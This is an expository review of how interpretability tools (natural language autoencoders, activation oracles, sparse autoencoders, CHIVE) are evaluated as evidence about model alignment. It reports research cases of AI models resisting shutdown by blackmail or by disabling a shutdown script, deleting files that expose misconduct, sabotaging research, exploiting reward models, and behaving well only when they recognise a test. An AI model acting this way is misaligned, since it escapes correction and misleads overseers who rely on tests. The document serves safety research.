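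2. They insert *h* into a prompt for the first copy, in the place where a word would normally go. This copy, called the verbalizer, writes four or five short passages describing *h*.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces an activation *ĥ*.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. They train the reconstructor to reduce it, and they reward the verbalizer for descriptions that keep it small.

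The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score does not require the text to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs its text became garbled while the score went up. So before the main training, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off partway and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They then used ordinary training to teach the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce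 the activations from the guesses. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The method trains a verbalizer on Claude's guesses, which are not judgments about anyone's behavior, so it avoids the labels that most probes need. However, Claude made the guesses by reading the text. Like an activation oracle, the verbalizer might reconstruct the text from the activation and base its own guesses on the reconstruction.

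### High scores for false descriptions

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. Suppose the verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the rest with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

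In an experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained one autoencoder on Claude's best guesses and another on statements that they had told Claude to make false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment for the finding that autoencoders with different starting points can reconstruct about equally well while differing in how plausible their explanations are. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text the model had been reading.

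| Claude's starting descriptions | Final variance explained | Plausible claims before the main training | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The main training almost closed the gap in score but not in truthfulness, and it made the normally trained autoencoder less truthful than it was at the start. One likely reason the scores ended up so close is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false. An autoencoder trained only on the part of Claude's guess about the end of the text still reached 0.67, so a little accurate information about the last few words may be enough for a good score.

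The training removes some kinds of bad description. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a sentence to every one of Claude's guesses saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, and when it does, the training does not penalize it.

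These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup for the same model. A much larger share of the claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible: about 64 percent of those about a text's theme, 28 percent of those about named people or things, and 24 percent of those about details. Yet that autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed, but it does not support using variance explained as a measure of truth.

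Lek and colleagues checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a separate language model that saw only an explanation could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. An explanation can contain a lot of information about an activation even when the source text does not support most of its claims.

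Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, the rate rose along with the reconstruction score. Across training, the score had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combines false claims and writing defects. This does not show that better reconstruction causes false claims, because almost anything that increases steadily during training would correlate with the score. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more false claims.

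The score can also give no credit for a true statement. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The true description "it points left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and the smallest average error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well, and rewarding descriptions that help it remove the blur. If the blurred copy lies somewhere between right and up, knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps. On three models this change kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims,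 although they acknowledge that the new reward can still favor unsupported wording.

### Whether the reconstructor can spot a false claim

If the reconstructor did worse whenever a description contained a falsehood, researchers could use it to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. The effects were noisy, and they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern reflects closeness rather than truth, since deleting a relevant falsehood should hurt as much as deleting an irrelevant one if only truth mattered. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes cases where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false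 claim.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one of the released autoencoders more directly, by checking whether its reconstructor ranked the correct description of an activation above alternatives. The reconstructor ranked it above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 35 comparisons the standard error was 6.7 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from chance.

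Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own explanations as true. Given how many false claims Lek and colleagues found, many of these explanations probably already contained errors, so the test mostly compared a partly false description with a slightly worse one. More accurate descriptions might give a better result. On the other hand, Denamganaï scored the reconstructor's choices against the real activation, which a human reader of the explanation never sees.

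So far, there is little evidence that the verbalizer and the reconstructor develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information, although they could because they train together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and each change lowered the score only slightly. Denamganaï found the same when an unrelated model rewrote the explanations. The reconstructor seems to use roughly what a human reader would understand from the text, including the parts that are false.

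All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Safety teams are more interested in claims about what the model believes or intends, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that their results on false claims do not extend to those.

### Evaluation awareness and hidden motives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the transcript if the autoencoder's explanation of any token referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

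The researchers could not look up what the model believed, so they changed things that ought to affect its belief. Steering the model toward or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate of flags in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These checks do not depend on how the model behaved, because the researchers knew which transcripts came from tests and which prompts they had rewritten.

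The checks depend on what the prompts were like, and Šekrst and Geld point out that this leaves another explanation open. An activation that represented only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to the same changes in the same way. For example, a model can represent a question as typical of chemistry exams without concluding that someone is testing its safety. The results are good evidence that the autoencoder detects a difference between tests and real use, but weaker evidence that it detects a belief about being tested.

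The model openly voiced suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This was therefore the only evaluation where behavior offered a substantial check on the autoencoder, and the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's words did. It missed cases partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a long response, but even its explanations for tokens right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it.

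The autoencoder was more successful with a fault that nobody had implanted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the explanations, references to Russian appeared long before the model wrote any, as though it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The fault was obvious from the outputs, but the hypothesis about its cause came from internal evidence, and the training data confirmed it independently of both the tool and the model's behavior. Developers have the training data for their own models, so this check is more widely available than one that requires an implanted behavior, but it works only for faults that leave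 a recognizable trace in the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the audit of the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, this time with an AI agent as the investigator. According to Anthropic, the agent found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it could use the autoencoder but not the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for that response, and found that they described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

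The improvement is substantial because earlier auditors had needed the training data to succeed. The result still depends on an implanted motive, since nobody could have scored the agent's answers without knowing what the trainers had done. Knowing about the implant also helped the researchers choose a layer to read. They used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer, two-thirds of the way through, revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them. A team auditing a new model would not know which layer to choose, and could be falsely reassured if it found no hidden motive in the wrong one.

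In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied natural language autoencoders to the difference in activations between models that hide a secret word and the original models. They recovered the word for most of the models. Here too, the correct word was known because it had been implanted, and the comparison needed an original model without the secret.

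### Editing an explanation and watching the output

Researchers can test a description by changing it and seeing whether the model changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", which the model usually completed with a rhyme on "rabbit". The explanation for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference *Δ* between the two rebuilt activations. They then added this difference to the model's real activation:

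*h*_new = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖

where *α* sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time the edit worked as intended, with "mouse" or "house" as the most common endings.

Adding the idea of a mouse might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no odd number for the model to copy. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could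 not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

They take the result as evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the edit works much like a new line in the prompt. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but the activation might encode a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

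They still regard intervention as a better test than reconstruction, and illustrate this with an earlier Anthropic experiment. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the intermediate step, they would probably have predicted the wrong city.

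In both kinds of experiment, the researchers still judged the explanation by the model's behavior. But they produced that behavior by changing something inside the model, and nobody had to label the original response as honest or deceptive. This could help in some cases where ordinary behavior misleads. If a model passes a test only because it recognizes the test, an edit that removes the recognition might cause it to misbehave openly.

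The opposite result would be much harder to interpret. If the model kept behaving well after the edit, it might be well-behaved, or the edit might have failed, as the rhyme edit did about half the time. The researchers would also need the right hypothesis about what to edit. Two different algorithms can also pass the same intervention tests, as happened in the tiny networks trained on XOR.

### Agreement between internal methods

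Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their explanations with the results of other tools. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own answer. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

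Researchers found strong agreement between explanations and sparse autoencoder features, though it was hard to measure because the explanations were usually more specific than the features. Some of this agreement is informative. A verbalizer is a full language model and can invent content, whereas a sparse autoencoder performs a simple calculation on the activation and has much less capacity to do so. If both indicate the same concept, the verbalizer probably did not invent it.

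The two tools are less independent in other ways. Both are trained to reconstruct activations from the same kind of model, and both respond strongly to the subject of the text. If a prompt looks like a benchmark question, both may produce output about evaluations because of its subject, regardless of how the model interprets it. Agreement between them is therefore better evidence about what an activation contains than about how the model uses it. The attribution graph adds evidence about use because it estimates the effect on the output, but that again ties the explanation to behavior.

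When tools give conflicting results, researchers need independent evidence to tell which one is right. In the audit of the model that exploits reward models, the sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them. The natural language autoencoder's output sometimes described the motive. Anthropic knew what it had trained into the model, so it could tell that this output was correct.

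Haklay and colleagues tried to score their automated researcher without relying on the published accounts of circuits that had turned out to be unreliable. The automated researcher sorts attention heads into groups that supposedly do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights that determine where a head looks and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions for the next token, and averaged the two:

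distance between two heads = ½ (change from swapping where they look + change from swapping what they pass on)

A grouping scores well if heads are close to others in their own group and far from heads in other groups. On five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The automated researcher's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts'. Groupings that scored higher tended to match the experts' more closely on four of the tasks, with essentially no relationship on the fifth.

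The method needs no expert answers and no judgment about whether the model behaved well, but the distances come entirely from the model's outputs. It also scores only the grouping, so if the automated researcher correctly grouped five heads but gave a false account of what they do, its score would not change. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Proofs built on an explanation

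An explanation of a network can also be the basis for a mathematical proof about what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest of several numbers, and proved a lower bound on each one's accuracy.

Four numbers, each from a list of 64, give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. A shorter proof uses an account of the mechanism to cover many inputs at once, for example by showing that the network always attends most to the largest number when the others are much smaller. The proof must assume the worst about anything the account leaves out, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. An explanation is therefore good to the extent that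 it yields a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave higher guarantees. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights with no evident structure. Each had little effect, but their worst-case effects added up over successive steps of the proof.

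A proof can also show that a seemingly complete explanation is incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) were the third team to explain how networks learn group operations, and they turned their explanation into a proof. For networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, the proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The two earlier explanations, taken alone, yielded no useful guarantee.

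Such a proof is still about behavior, since accuracy is a fact about outputs. But it covers every possible input, including untried ones, so a network could not pass by behaving well only when tested. No other test in this section removes the problem of extrapolation in this way. However, someone has to define the correct output for every input in advance. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written a comparable definition of honesty for a language model. Even with such a definition, a deployed model is so much larger than the networks in these proofs that its unexplained irregularities would probably leave no guarantee.

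## How much an internal reading adds to behavioral evidence

Researchers can measure what a tool adds to a careful reading of a transcript by giving two investigators the same transcript, letting only one use the tool, and comparing their answers to questions with known answers. In August 2026, a team from Anthropic and its Fellows program for outside researchers published such a comparison, using behavior that nobody had implanted.

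### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which looks for odd behavior in ordinary models and tests what causes it. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
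2. Have an investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of them.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collect 30 new responses each time, and measure how much the frequency of the behavior changes.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically saying it ran from 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 responses. It had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

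Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into test questions. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the frequency by 50 points or more and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. The "no" edits are plausible because the investigator had thought them worth trying. The researchers removed vague explanations, results that did not repeat, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

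Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also use up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the AUROC for predictors from three companies.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
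| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools did not help with questions about Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call, rewrote the instructions by hand, and ran another model overnight to optimize the setup. In the settings they varied for Opus, the tools changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 percent interval included zero. The researchers had little reason to want this result, since Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles and his three co-authors work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own safety assessments.

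### Why the tools did not help

The tools did help on some questions. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM as the best small model for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that generate text and models that do not, so the predictor concluded that the reminder would have little effect. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a change from 50 to 25 percent, which was the right direction.

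In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed the lookup to the channel's fame. Its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter fell from 56 to 32 percent, but changing the default eliminated the behavior.

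The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior, and it found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of these edits, compared with 30 percent of edits that made no difference. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, so that prediction evidently already reflected nearly all of this information.

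This helps explain why the same tools did better on implanted behaviors. If researchers train a model to hide a secret word, the word may appear in its activations but not in the prompt, so an investigator can look for content that didn't come from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt, which anyone reading the transcript can see.

Some researchers defend internal tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published successes of the natural language autoencoder, including the Russian replies, which came from badly translated training examples. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five guesses at its cause. For every behavior, both models named the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 guessed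 it first in nine of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, and someone still had to find out which guess was right. But the result weakens the claim that these discoveries needed an internal tool.

### Predictions made before the outcome is known

CHIVE's labels are behavioral, since they come from counting responses. The test still avoids one kind of circularity, because the predictor has to answer before it sees how the model responds to the edited prompt. Nobody used those responses to train the tool, choose a layer or interpret a reading. A predictor that relies on a mistaken reading therefore has a real chance of being wrong, whereas a team that already knows the outcome can choose a reading that fits it.

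Recording the prediction in advance does not prevent correlated errors. If a model recognizes both prompts as tests, it may behave well on both, and a prediction of no change will then count as correct.

A correct prediction does not show that the tool contributed anything, so CHIVE needs its transcript-only predictor for comparison. The predictors could not edit activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The results therefore do not cover steering.

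### How far the negative result extends

Karvonen and colleagues got their labels by sampling the model, so anyone with access to the model could find the answers without an interpretability tool. Developers want these tools for questions that sampling can't answer. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the researchers add that most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly, which could make an internal tool more useful.

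System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's capabilities and safety, also tend to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. CHIVE does not test claims about belief. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this one is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it thought doing so was wrong. That is a claim about what the model would have done in other circumstances, and the tools did not help with claims of that type. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive evidence only.

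In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one author says the result counts against the tools but does not test the strongest case for them. That case concerns situations where behavioral methods are hard to apply. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it recognizes that it is being tested, and it is very difficult to build a realistic test in which a model could kill a person. Or a model might knowingly give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

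A later experiment suggests that better access to a model's internals can help. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play a separate role, the "observer", which shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the computation behind the assistant's replies. They trained it to answer questions about what the assistant had done or would do, and took the correct answers from the assistant's actual responses or from traits hidden in its instructions. In five evaluations, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's AUROC averaged 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read only the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

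The researchers attribute part of the observer's success to information that outsiders lack, because two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both models did much worse than the outside model without this training, so the training may have suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after the same training. When the Qwen3.6 observer and the outside model could both reason before answering, they scored about the same. The observer's answers are also outputs of the model under investigation, so a model that deceives its users might also deceive its investigators when acting as the observer.

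### What a clean reading does to the risk

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on a number that developers seldom know. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is misaligned, and behavioral tests catch 70 percent of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. Out of 100 such models, 10 would be misaligned and the tests would catch 7, leaving 3 misaligned models among the 93 that pass. Passing the tests therefore lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10 to about 3.2 percent.

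The team then uses an internal tool with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Let *s* be the tool's sensitivity on the misaligned models that the behavioral tests missed. If the reading is also clean, then

risk = 0.03(1 − *s*) / [0.03(1 − *s*) + 0.90 × 0.95]

The table gives the risk for several values of *s*, along with the risk if the tool flags the model instead.

| Sensitivity on models the tests missed | Risk after a clean reading | Risk after a flag |
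|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 25% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

In the first row, a clean reading cuts the risk by a factor of about nine. With a sensitivity of 10 percent, a clean reading leaves the risk almost unchanged. In the last row, the tool flags models with hidden misalignment exactly as often as aligned ones, so its reading provides no information.

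Suppose the developer validated the tool on 100 misaligned models that the behavioral tests had caught, and the tool flagged 90 of them. As with the imperfect laboratory test in the medical example, that result is compatible with every row, because the sample included no models that the tests had missed.

Reviewers can still give the tool partial credit. If they think sensitivities of 90 and 10 percent are equally likely, they should use the average of 50 percent, which gives a risk of 1.7 percent. But that 50 percent is a guess. If it is too high, it will be too high for every model the developer checks with the tool, so the errors will not average out over several releases.

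Ten misaligned models that the behavioral tests had missed would be enough to replace the guess about the tool's sensitivity with a rough estimate. A tool with 90 percent sensitivity would flag about nine of them, and a tool with 10 percent sensitivity would flag about one. Even ten such models are hard to get, because someone has to know that they are misaligned although they pass the tests. The closest available substitutes are models that misbehave only under a condition known to their trainers.

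### Internal evidence in system cards

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported that the model took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypot prompts. In one of them, the model could delete files that would expose its misconduct. But more than 80 percent of the time, the model also said that the situation looked like a test, so the researchers wanted to know whether it was behaving well because it recognized the test.

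They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were steering vectors built from contrasting prompts, such as a statement that the assistant is being tested and a statement that it is talking to a user. They then steered the model away from each direction as it responded.

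Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model voice suspicion much less often. With some directions, the model also began to take misaligned actions, at a rate of 8 to 9 percent in the highest case and 1 to 5 percent or zero in most others. When the researchers steered against ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen features, the model took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the disturbance alone did not cause the misaligned actions, but it is a weaker control for the four contrast directions, whose strength the researchers had not matched to the features.

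In another test, which used 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved on about 11 percent of the honeypot prompts and more than 40 percent of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways.

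The card supports a weaker claim than Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which describes the experiment as revealing that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8 percent. The figure of 8 to 9 percent is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to make its effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. The figure is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it thought a situation was real.

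The steering may also have done more than suppress the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic thinks it possible but unlikely that a direction combines this recognition with ethical behavior, so that removing one removes the other, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing it, which the unsteered model rarely does when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or led it to take every available action without thinking about the ethics.

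Even with these doubts, the experiment is one of the better uses of internal evidence. The behavioral score was suspiciously clean, and the researchers turned a hypothesis about the model's internals into a new behavioral test that gave a different result. Reading the activations without changing them was much less informative. When responses from an earlier version of the model voiced no suspicion, four of the autoencoder features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which ones would be misaligned.

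The researchers checked that the steering worked by counting how often the model voiced suspicion, but this count may miss cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic met this problem in 2026 with a later model. Steering Opus 4.6 reduced the suspicion it voiced, but the effect on unvoiced suspicion was less clear. The steered model also became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognizes misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Only the first explanation would be a reason to distrust the behavioral results, and the steering experiment could not distinguish between the two.

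Anthropic dealt with the same problem in Claude Haiku 4.5 by declining to publish full results for three families of scenarios, which involved blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage from the model's card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model's responses had often included statements that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior in those scenarios to represent what it would do in a real situation. Leaving out a misleading score is sometimes safer than supporting it with an internal reading of unknown accuracy.

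By 2026 Anthropic was using a wider range of tools, including activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features, which its card for Opus 4.6 lists as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. For Claude Mythos Preview, it also used a model that describes activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, says that this tool's descriptions may be made up, but that the card treats consistent mentions of a concept across many tokens as solid evidence. Repetition does rule out a random slip, but the tool could still repeat a systematic mistake, such as naming whatever the text is about, because all the tokens come from one transcript and the same tool describes them all.

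Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards do not state what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the tools added. They also cannot tell from a single overall risk rating how much it depends on internal evidence. For example, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes Anthropic's assessment that the alignment risk is very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A developer could show how much internal readings affected its rating by also giving the rating it would have reached without them.

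### Judging tools by proxy tasks

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues more fully for judging tools by proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that researchers cannot yet test. For example, researchers might look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively, as a step toward understanding deception in future models.

The team bases its argument mainly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and usually measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It now thinks this measure taught it little about whether the tools were useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but the classifier mostly did not. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority.

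The proposal also requires researchers to try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused, because it could not both finish its math problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They had explained a worrying behavior without looking inside the model, so an internal tool would have had little to add.

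A proxy can stop tracking its target. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark only because it responds to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies could mislead them, and to replace proxies that no longer serve the goal.

That advice is sensible, but researchers use a proxy because they cannot measure the target, so they may not notice when the two diverge. Suppose a detector scores 95 percent on a fixed set of transcripts in which models admit they are lying. If newer models stop admitting it in their transcripts, the detector will become useless on them but will still score 95 percent on the old ones.

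Researchers can reduce this danger by rebuilding the test with each new generation of models and by using several proxies that work in different ways. If a tool does well on one proxy and badly on another, at least one of them is a poor guide to the target, though proxies that agree may still share a flaw. All three tools in the CHIVE study did badly there, but they had helped in earlier audits of models with implanted behaviors. Either success on implants does not carry over to ordinary behavior, or these tools are poorly suited to the questions in CHIVE. Developers would need to know which is true before relying on either result.

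*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum essay, objects that proxy tasks push researchers away from understanding models. Internal methods take more work than black-box ones but have to beat them on the same measure, so the research that survives is whatever improves the score, even if it explains nothing.

This objection is weak for a safety case, because a team that cites an internal reading as additional evidence should show that it adds something. The objection is stronger when the same standard is used to decide what research to pursue, because a method that adds nothing while transcripts are informative might become valuable if models learn to keep their reasoning out of the transcripts. CHIVE cannot show whether that will happen, since its predictors could already answer most of the questions from the transcript.

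### What to report

A team that cites an internal reading should state three things about the tool:

- **The source of its labels.** The team should say who or what decided which examples were deceptive, and whether it used the same labels to train the tool, choose its settings and test it. If the behavioral tests relied on the same judge, readers need to know that too.
- **A transcript-only baseline.** An investigator of equal ability should examine the same transcripts without the tool. The team should then report both results and identify any conclusions that came only from the tool.
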